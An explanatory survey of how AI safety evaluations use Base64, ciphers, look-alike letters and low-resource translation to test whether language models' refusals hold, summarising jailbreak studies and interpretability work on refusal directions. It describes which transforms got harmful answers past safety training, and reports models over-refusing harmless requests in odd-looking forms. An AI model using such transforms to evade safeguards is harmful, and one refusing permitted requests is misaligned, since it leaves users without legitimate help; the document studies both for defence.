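# Encodings, Ciphers and Low-Resource Translation in AI Safety Evaluation

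## What obfuscation transforms are and how safety tests use them

An obfuscation transform is a rule that changes the surface form of a text while leaving its meaning recoverable. Examples include Base64 encoding, letter ciphers, respelling and translation. Safety researchers apply these transforms to harmful requests because a large language model may refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in another form. A model may also refuse harmless text because of how it looks, or misread the text and answer a different question.

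### Training, refusals and tokens

A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual order. Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge and the ability to continue a text. They then fine-tune it, using supervised training on example dialogues to teach it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning to reward the outputs people prefer and penalise the rest. Safety training applies both methods to harmful requests, with refusals as the examples to copy or the outputs to reward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes safety training as a core part of modern models, but a fragile one. It cites Jain and colleagues, who argued that safety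 fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper around a model's abilities without removing them, so a model that refuses can still have the knowledge it withholds.

Models take in text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, and most vocabularies are built with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates it with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair (s and h) and merges it into a new unit, "sh". It then merges the space with "sh", then e with s, and so on. On a real training corpus, this continues until the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rare strings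 stay split into fragments.

Since English dominates most training text, plain English takes few tokens and almost everything else needs more. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran a 613-character passage of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through the tokenizer of OpenAI's model GPT-4o and counted 128 tokens. The same passage took 294 tokens when every letter was shifted three places along the alphabet. Translation can also raise the count, by an amount that depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Across 997 matched sentences, Churchill and Skiena found that Hindi needed on average 4.83 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 1.59 times as many with GPT-4o's.

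### The families of transforms

An obfuscation transform is a rule T that turns a plain request x, normally in English, into T(x), the text the model receives. A reader who knows the rule must be able to recover the meaning of x from T(x). Some transforms can be reversed exactly. Decoding Base64, for example, returns every character of the original. With other transforms, the reader can recover the meaning but not always the exact wording. Removing the vowels from "cat" leaves "ct", which could also be "cot" or "cut", so the reader has to work out the word from the rest of the sentence. If the request was translated into another language, a translation back into English may well use different words from the original.

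| Family | What a reader needs | What "cat" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | a public rule, no key | Y2F0 (Base64) |
| Cipher | a letter mapping or a key | png (ROT13) |
| Character change | an eye for the spelling | c4t, or ct |
| Language change | the language or script | ikati (Zulu), billi (Hindi in Latin letters) |

Encodings exist for convenience. Programs use Base64, for example, to move data through channels that accept only a limited set of characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies an encoder that takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, regroups them as four 6-bit numbers and looks each number up in a 64-character alphabet. The three bytes of "cat" give the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52, which the alphabet maps to "Y2F0". The rule is public, so Base64 doesn't protect the data. Josefsson mentions security incidents in which people revealed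 a password by sharing a record of network traffic, unaware that anyone could decode the password.

A cipher replaces or rearranges letters according to a mapping or key. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png", and applying it again restores the original. Because its shift is fixed and widely known, ROT13 provides no secrecy and is similar to an encoding. If a cipher uses a newly invented substitution table, however, a model cannot have seen that table in pretraining and has to rely on what the prompt provides.

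Character changes alter part of the text but usually leave it legible to a person. They include leetspeak (digits and symbols for letters), dropped vowels, invisible characters between the visible ones, and look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a. Invisible characters and look-alike letters can be impossible to see on a screen, but the tokenizer still receives different characters. English examples are a poor guide to character changes in other languages. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sorts Korean obfuscations into changes of sound, shape, script, spacing and syllable structure, and inserted symbols or emoji. A toxicity classifier trained on such text made errors on 27% of the sound-based respellings, 35% of the changes to spacing and syllables, and 36% of the texts with inserted symbols.

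Language changes cover translation, transliteration (writing a language in another script) and code-switching (mixing languages within a sentence, as in "the billi is asleep"). Evaluators are especially interested in low-resource languages, those with little text in a model's training data, such as Zulu or Javanese. "Obfuscation" is a poor name for these changes, because a request in Zulu is ordinary writing to millions of people and is disguised only for a system built mostly on English. The choice of script also affects how many tokens a text needs. Churchill and Skiena found that Tamasheq, a language of the Sahara, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script.

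Encoding the word "cat" can change its tokens without changing its meaning, since a reader who knows the rule can still recover the word. A common word like "cat" usually has its own token. Its Base64 form, Y2F0, is rare, so a tokenizer will probably split it into fragments that also appear in many unrelated strings. Its ROT13 form, png, is a common string because it also names an image format, so the model may well receive a single familiar token with the wrong associations.

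A tester can transform the request, the answer or both. If the request is transformed, the model has to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. If only the answer is transformed, the request is in plain English but tells the model to reply in an encoding such as Base64. The harm is then easy to see in the request but harder for whoever reads the answer to recognise. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, an early study of why safety training fails, found that encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output. A result labelled only "Base64" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which was encoded. Models also change the form of their output without being asked. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 requests with look-alike letters to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the model produced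 Cyrillic text in 23 of its replies.

### Three outcomes and one rate

A model given a transformed harmful request may refuse, give a harmful answer, or misunderstand, neither refusing nor helping because it did not recover the original request. Wei and colleagues used much the same classes and called the third "unclear". Maddula adds a fourth class for empty or garbled replies, which made up 49 of 10,500.

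Misunderstandings can look like success. In Maddula's tests, small models often responded that they had decoded a Base64 request and then carried out some other task. Mistral 7B answered one request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and one about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Given a leetspeak request, it treated the token "573p", a disguised "step", as an image size and explained how to download a 573-by-573-pixel picture.

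Misunderstandings are common enough to change how a result should be read. Maddula put 300 harmful requests to five models, giving 1,500 replies for each form of the text. In plain English, 343 replies were harmful and 4 were misunderstandings. In Base64, with a short instruction and some emoji around it, 2 were harmful and 984 were misunderstandings. Counting only harmful answers would make the models look much safer in Base64. Yet of the 343 cases that had drawn a harmful answer in plain English, only 34 drew a safe response in Base64, and 299 ended in misunderstanding. However, Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers, and the model that scored the replies labelled them "misunderstanding" more readily than a human annotator did. All five models are also small. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions, so we shouldn't expect the same proportions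 from a large model.

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated transform, prompt and scoring rule. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers, give the standard formula:

ASR = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests, and Iₖ equals 1 if the model complied with request k and 0 if it did not. Studies differ in how they determine Iₖ. Lin and colleagues note that some search the reply for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

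Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests in plain English and gets 20 harmful answers and 180 refusals. The attack success rate is 20/200, or 10%. The evaluator then sends the same requests in a cipher and gets 30 harmful answers, 90 refusals and 80 misunderstandings, for a rate of 30/200, or 15%. But if the scoring rule counts every reply without an apology as a success, the 80 misunderstandings also count, and the same replies give a rate of 110/200, or 55%.

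Excluding the misunderstandings and dividing by the 120 requests the model seems to have understood gives 25%. That figure may be closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it assumes that the model understood every request it refused, and Maddula points out that a one-line refusal doesn't show this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Mistral 7B could not decode text in Unicode's mathematical bold letters at all, and refused all 100 harmful and all 100 harmless requests written in them.

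### Why evaluators use transforms

Much of this testing simulates misuse. Lin and colleagues define red teaming as a controlled exercise, typically run by a model's developer, that probes the model for harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix it. People who want forbidden help do disguise their requests, and although attacks have become harder, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps still sometimes works. An evaluator simulating misuse cares about the worst case, so one transform that reliably gets through matters more than a good average result across twenty that do not.

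Most unusual text comes from people who are hiding nothing. Maddula gives the examples of developers who paste Base64 strings and error logs into a coding assistant, and copied text that carries Cyrillic look-alikes or invisible characters from one website to another. The largest group is people who write in languages other than English. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its standard harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 areas of its usage policy. It reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to every conversation) and to 99.53% on its consumer site. The company also tests harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same seven languages, and the model refused none of these without a system prompt and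 0.34% on the site. For ordinary users, the second test matters as much as the first. The headline figures pool the seven languages, though, so the average could hide a weak result in one, and all seven are better represented in training data than Zulu or Javanese.

Transforms also let evaluators test whether a model's refusals depend on what a request means or on how it looks. If refusals depended only on meaning, a model able to read a transformed request T(x) would refuse it as often as the original x, and would still answer harmless requests in the same form. Wei and colleagues' hypothesis of mismatched generalization is that a model's general ability extends to input forms that safety training does not reach. It predicts too few refusals of harmful text in those forms. To test this prediction, evaluators need to measure whether the model can read the form, for example with the decoding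 rate, which is the share of transformed texts whose original the model can write out correctly. They also need to test harmless requests under the same transform, which they often leave out.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four models, in plain English and then in look-alike letters, which all four could mostly decode. In plain English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, under the same transform, refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama would look slightly safer in a test that used only harmful requests, but it no longer distinguished them from harmless ones, while Qwen mostly still did. The transformed requests also came with instructions explaining that the text was encoded. When Zhang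 and colleagues put the same instructions around ordinary text, they found that the instructions, not the letters, had caused the loss of this distinction in two of the four models.

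## Why safety training reaches fewer input forms than general ability does

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, and Wei and colleagues attribute mismatched generalization to this difference. Pretraining text includes some Base64, so a large model learns to read it and follow instructions written in it. Safety training uses a much smaller set of requests, nearly all in ordinary language, and developers in 2023 probably saw no reason to include Base64. As a result, the model can follow a harmful request written in Base64 but hasn't learned to refuse it.

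Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the commercial models they studied, so the step about safety training is an inference, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The step about pretraining has better support. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, found that GPT-4 could converse in Morse code and in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A cipher they made up from a random mapping of the alphabet did not work, even with more than ten worked examples in the prompt. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could decode only methods that occur in pretraining text. One failure was Bacon's cipher, which is simple for a person but rare in pretraining text and multiplies the number of tokens nearly eightfold.

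The usual training objective shows why refusals need not carry over. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, write the objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback as an average, over the training requests, of

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

x is a request and y an answer. R is the score from a reward model, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. The constant β sets how heavily training penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The average runs only over requests in the training set, so if the set contains no Base64, no term rewards refusing a request written in Base64. The model's behaviour on such requests depends on what carries over from the other requests, which may be a lot or very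 little.

Wei and colleagues' other failure mode, competing objectives, can occur in plain English. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, it might include harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that the model cannot follow if it refuses. The model may then comply even if safety training covered the request thoroughly, because another trained habit outweighs the refusal. The penalty on drift in the formula above adds to the problem by making training trade safety against staying close to the earlier model. Wei and colleagues therefore doubt that more data would fix competing objectives, whereas extending safety training to more kinds of text should at least help with mismatched generalization.

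### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. Developers had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have refused these requests. The researchers put each request through 30 methods, including a control that left it unchanged. They labelled the replies by hand because many came back encoded or with encoding errors. They also ran one harmless request under each method.

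| Base64 used for | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| neither (control) | 3% (1 of 32) | 0% |
| request only | 9% (3) | 0% |
| reply only | 6% (2) | 3% (1) |
| request and reply | 34% (11) | 38% (12) |

Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points, and 11 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 52%. The rise from the control to full Base64 is still too large to attribute to chance. Wei and colleagues' finding that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply has much weaker support. In these rows, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers when only the request was encoded and two when only the reply was, while Claude gave none in the first case and one in the second.

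Encoding only the request or only the reply produced five harmful answers in total from GPT-4, while encoding both produced eleven. For Claude, the numbers were one and twelve. The size of the combined effect suggests that the unfamiliar form of the request is not the whole explanation. A model writes its reply token by token, choosing each token based partly on what it has already written. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the reply helps determine whether the model goes on to refuse, a property that some of their competing-objectives methods also exploit. An instruction to answer in Base64 looks harmless, training rewards following it, and the usual refusal in English would violate it. On this reading, the encoded request keeps the refusal from being triggered, and the instruction to encode the reply discourages the model from giving one.

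The effect of the encoded reply could also be a case of mismatched generalization, since safety training probably contained no refusals written in Base64 either. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also cannot show whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, because that would require examining their internal activations.

GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed much safer under Base64 because it could not read the encoding. It gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests, the same as in plain English, but it refused only 6% and misunderstood the other 91%. It also failed the harmless request. By contrast, role-play prompts, which rely on competing objectives, worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. A newer model can therefore become more resistant to one kind of failure while gaining the ability that exposes it to the other.

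Wei and colleagues argue from this comparison for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Larger models learn to read more input forms, and users can combine those forms, so the inputs that safety training has to cover multiply faster than anyone can list them. A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag text it can't decode, and even skilled human labellers may struggle with such text. Wei and colleagues gave ROT13 as a likely next case because GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in it but a successor might.

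I find the negative half of this argument stronger than the positive half.

It explains why a narrow training set or a weak filter will miss some inputs, but it doesn't provide a way to measure whether a safety mechanism is sophisticated enough.

### Distance from ordinary language

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) claim in *CodeAttack* that safety training generalizes less well the further an input is from natural language. They presented harmful requests to eight models as programming tasks, in three versions that they ranked by similarity to ordinary prose. The average attack success rate rose from about half in the version closest to prose to more than three-quarters in the furthest.

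The individual models don't follow the average. Between the middle version and the furthest one, the rate rose sharply in three of them (two releases of GPT-4, and Claude 2) and fell in the other five. In Llama 2 7B it fell from 88% to 54%. Ren and colleagues found that the weaker models often misread the task in its furthest version. Distance therefore seems to have two opposing effects, which a simple product can represent:

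share of harmful answers = u × (1 − r)

As the text of a request becomes stranger, a model may refuse a smaller share of the requests it understands, which raises the rate of harmful answers, but it also understands fewer requests, which lowers that rate. Harmful answers should therefore be most common in forms that the model can still read but has rarely learned to refuse, and as models improve, these forms should be further from ordinary text. Wei and colleagues' results for ROT13 fit this account. GPT-4 misunderstood 62% of the ROT13 requests, gave harmful answers to 16% and refused 22%. In leetspeak, which is much closer to English, it misunderstood only 6% and refused 84%.

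"Distance" is also a loose term here. Ren and colleagues ranked their versions by intuition, and they point out that a cipher that looks alien to a person may be less alien to a model. They also found weaker safety in less popular programming languages. Go is about as unlike English prose as Python is, so rarity in the training data seems to explain that result better than distance does. They explain the method's success differently, arguing that training on code biases models towards completing a program over avoiding a risk. That would be a case of competing objectives, and it would increase the harm even if distance made no difference.

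### Whether stronger models are less safe under ciphers

Yuan and colleagues claim that more powerful models give less safe replies under a cipher. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 categories of unsafe request, in English and Chinese, with a system prompt that explained the cipher and gave three sample exchanges. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies. When they replaced English letters with numeric ASCII codes, an average of 23.7% of GPT-3.5's replies across the categories were unsafe, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's.

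Most of that difference may come from comprehension. For requests about crime, Yuan and colleagues also had people check whether 50 replies per cipher were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the request. Under ASCII codes, all of GPT-4's replies were valid, as were 48% of GPT-3.5's. In the same category, 68.3% of GPT-4's replies and 37.2% of GPT-3.5's were unsafe. If every unsafe reply was valid, about 78% of GPT-3.5's valid replies were unsafe, against 68% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 understood more requests, but by this estimate it was no more likely to reply unsafely to those it understood.

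Claude 2 is a clearer exception. It gave valid replies to 96% of the crime requests written in ASCII codes, and none of its replies was unsafe. A model must be able to use an input form to fail in this way, but that ability does not always lead to the failure.

The sample exchanges matter as much as the cipher. They contained harmful answers in the main tests, and Yuan and colleagues varied them to measure their effect. For requests about crime, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 1% with harmful samples in plain English, 6.5% with ASCII codes and no samples, and 68.3% with both harmful samples and ASCII codes. Replacing the harmful samples with harmless ones lowered the rate under ASCII codes to 2%. The main result therefore reflects the combined effect of the cipher and the harmful samples, much as the Base64 experiment measured the request and reply together. In another control, which kept the framing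 but left the text in ordinary English, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 70.9%, about as high as under any real cipher.

The less prominent results of these tests provide the best evidence for mismatched generalization. Even with harmless samples, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 25.6% of requests in the Caesar cipher and 39.7% in Morse code, compared with none in plain English without samples. The rate was 2% in ASCII codes, which GPT-4 handled at least as well as the other two, so the gap depends on the particular form as well as on the model.

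### Adding the missing forms to safety training

Yuan and colleagues suggest including enciphered text in safety training. If refusals fail because the training data lacked a form, adding that form should restore them. Claude v1.3 is an early example of this kind of targeted training. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play method they tried failed. But the model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. Other methods still worked, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one drew a harmful answer.

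Shen and colleagues tested the idea directly for languages. They first gave GPT-4 harmful requests that they had translated by machine. Among replies that engaged with the request, 0% to 2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. They then trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta model without safety training, on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They translated the dataset so that five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu) had equal shares.

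| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised training on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Supervised training cut the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages but only about 10 in low-resource ones, although both had the same amount of data. Adding reinforcement learning undid part of the gain. The reward model's poor accuracy in low-resource languages explains much of this. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time, about chance, in low-resource ones. A reward model must distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer in Igbo, for example, to train another model to prefer the refusal. Training on a single low-resource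 language did not help either, even in low-resource languages.

These rates leave out the many irrelevant replies. After supervised training, only 28.2% of replies in low-resource languages engaged with the request, against 37.8% in high-resource ones. Multiplying each average rate by the average share of replies that engaged gives a rough attack success rate over all requests. In low-resource languages, it was about 20% both before and after the training. For Meta's chat version, the order reverses, with about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, because that model engaged with far more requests in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues' measure is better for testing whether refusals transfer, but it is less informative about how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

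Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, where the model saw too little of these languages to learn from safety data in them. The reward model's poor performance supports this, but their direct test is weaker evidence. They repeated the supervised training on a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same. Poor machine translation could also explain some of the result, since it would have damaged the low-resource training data most.

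Some later work is more encouraging. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even against the same categories of harm. Training on several languages improved safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. By contrast, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). All three became less safe on a multilingual test, with attack success rates rising by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. In languages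 absent from the training data, the effect varied with the base model. Adding input forms to safety training can evidently improve safety, but the quality of the examples matters at least as much as the range of languages.

### Training a model to reason about the rules

Another approach is to teach the model why it should refuse, in the hope that the reasons will carry over to input forms missing from the training examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that ordinary refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts. Training models to reason through safety guidelines for each request improved their resistance to attacks unlike those in training.

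OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar method for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt and has a model generate reasoning and answers that refer to them. Supervised training on these examples, with the rules removed from the prompt, teaches the model to recall the rules by itself. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply, as scored by a reward model that is given the rules.

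OpenAI illustrates the result with a harmful request in ROT13. The model o1 decodes it letter by letter in its reasoning, recognises a request for help in evading the police, compares it with the rules and refuses. This suggests how general ability could extend safety training to more input forms. Once the model has decoded the request in its reasoning, it can apply what it learned from plain requests. The example supports half of Wei and colleagues' forecast. A later model did learn to handle ROT13, but it also refused the harmful request.

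We can't tell from one sample how reliably this happens. OpenAI states that the method generalizes strongly outside the training distribution, but its announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English requests and doesn't specify which forms the safety training included. If ROT13 was among them, the refusal is evidence of successful training on that form rather than transfer to a new one. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted more attacks than earlier models and refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the look-alike letters, searched the XSTest paper and found no mention of encodings or ciphers, so we can't infer from this result how o1 treats a harmless request in ROT13.

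### The cost in refusals of harmless text

Zhang and colleagues measured that effect by repeating their look-alike test on each stage of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published the training recipe and released the model at every stage. All the versions come from the same base weights, so differences between them come from the training. The main measure is the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

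| Training stage completed | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Look-alike: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap: plain / look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 100% / 45% | 99% / 79% | 55 / 20 points |
| Preference training | 96% / 17% | 90% / 61% | 79 / 29 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 96% / 16% | 94% / 48% | 80 / 46 points |

Tülu's developers added harmless examples to the training data to reduce needless refusals. Over the later stages, refusals of harmless requests fell by 29 points in plain English and 31 points in look-alike form, so the training clearly reached both forms. But the look-alike form started so far behind that the difference between the two harm gaps barely changed, from 35 points to 34. At the end, the model still refused almost half of the harmless look-alike requests, three times the rate in plain English.

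This failure is the opposite of the one in the Base64 experiment, because Tülu 3 refused much of the harmless text as well as nearly all of the harmful text. In both cases, training had taught the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in plain English, but the distinction carried over only partly. Whether a model refuses too little or too much may depend on what it does by default with odd-looking text.

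The Tülu result covers one small model and one transform. Results for two other transforms pointed in the same direction, but models often repeated the encoded text back, which could be wrongly scored as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues discounted several of those results. A direct test of transfer would train a model on some transforms, then test it with both harmless and harmful requests on a transform kept out of both safety training and development.

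## What happens inside a model when a harmful request is encoded or translated

A model that answers a harmful request written in Zulu or in a cipher may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers can rarely tell which from the reply alone. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a request and writing the first word of an answer. Nearly all of this work uses small open models, because outsiders can't record the activations of commercial ones.

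### Reading activations

A language model processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and look for directions that correspond to concepts such as harm.

One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher feeds the model harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the probe sorts new requests correctly, that layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

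A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses the information, and because a probe has thousands of numbers to weigh, it can succeed for trivial reasons. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a study of how models turn detection into refusal, reports that probes for politically sensitive questions can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. Their accuracy differed only on a category of question left out of training, where probes trained on the real labels scored 91% to 100% and those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

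The other main tool is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated as a difference of means:

r = (1/|H|) · Σ h(x) over x in H − (1/|S|) · Σ h(x) over x in S

H is a set of harmful requests, S is a set of harmless ones, and |H| and |S| are their sizes. h(x) is the activation for request x at one layer and one token position, usually between the end of the request and the start of the answer. The formula gives a candidate direction for every layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues keep the one that most affects refusal. They found that changing activations along this single direction largely controlled whether the model refused, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for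 three physical benefits of yoga, it replied that yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal then looks like a threshold on a projection:

refuse if r̂ · h(x) > τ

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, r̂ · h(x) measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and τ is the cut-off. This is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each kind. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a single threshold is a fair first approximation.

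### Detection failures and triggering failures

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. In English, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference of means is (4, 0), so an activation's projection onto that direction is its first number. The threshold is 3, and the example also includes two invented languages, A and B.

| Requests | Average activation | Projection | Outcome |
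|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 1 | answer |
| English, harmful | (5, 2) | 5 | refusal |
| Language A, harmless | (1, 3) | 1 | answer |
| Language A, harmful | (2, 9) | 2 | answer |
| Language B, harmless | (1, 4) | 1 | answer |
| Language B, harmful | (1, 4) | 1 | answer |

In language A, the second number clearly separates harmful from harmless requests, and a probe trained on that language would detect the difference. The model still answers because too little of that difference lies along the refusal direction. This is a triggering failure. In language B, the two groups have the same average, so there is no difference between them to trigger a refusal. This is a detection failure. A test that only counts refusals gives the same result for both failures.

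Triggering and detection failures may need different repairs. Mismatched generalization would appear inside the model as a triggering failure, so more safety training in that encoding or language might help. After a detection failure, the model may first need to learn the language. There is independent evidence that recognising harm and acting on it are separate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that open models of up to 32 billion parameters can lose most of their ability to produce harmful content and still recognise and explain harm.

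### Eighteen languages and four kinds of change

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both failures in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English set, and gave each a harmless twin of the same structure and length. A request for a letter inciting violence, for example, became one for a letter encouraging peace. They then put every pair through four kinds of change in 18 languages, sorted into tiers by the amount of training data:

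- Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French
- Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese
- Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili
- Tier 4: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese

The first change was ordinary machine translation. The second, "translationese", translated the text into the target language, back into English, and then into the target language again. Transliteration put a translated request into another script. Code-switching translated only the words that distinguished the request from its harmless counterpart and left the rest in English.

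Under ordinary translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. Ifebi and colleagues also classified each combination of language and change by whether the model mostly refused. By that measure, refusals dropped sharply at Tier 3 for all three models.

| Model | Mostly refused, Tier 1 | Mostly refused, Tier 2 | Mostly refused, Tier 3 | Attack success, translation only, Tier 4 |
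|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% | nearly 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% | about 55% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% | about 35% |

For Tiers 1 to 3, probes trained separately on each language had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even where the model rarely refused. Detection degraded only in Tier 4, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers. On this evidence, Tier 3 resembles language A in the example and Tier 4 is closer to language B.

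When Ifebi and colleagues classified the failures layer by layer, most were "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. A few in Tier 4 were pure detection failures, and none combined a strong harm signal with suppressed refusal. The harm signal in Tier 3 therefore seems to be readable but faint. The probes may also overstate how well the models represent harm, because the harmless twins match the harmful requests in structure but not in vocabulary. A probe could score well by detecting words like "violence", even if the model had no general representation of harm.

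The success rates probably include misunderstandings, because any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a success. The filter for incoherent replies checked language, length and characters, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. Llama's 100% success rate for translated Yoruba therefore means only that it never refused.

Transliteration had its largest effect on languages that don't normally use Latin letters. Llama's success rate for Hindi was 15% in Hindi script and 99% in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use to type every day. For Korean, Aya's rate went from 14% to 98%. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to a detection failure, in which the harm representation collapses before it can affect refusal. Misunderstanding probably contributes too, since their romanized Chinese has no tone marks and one spelling can stand for dozens of characters.

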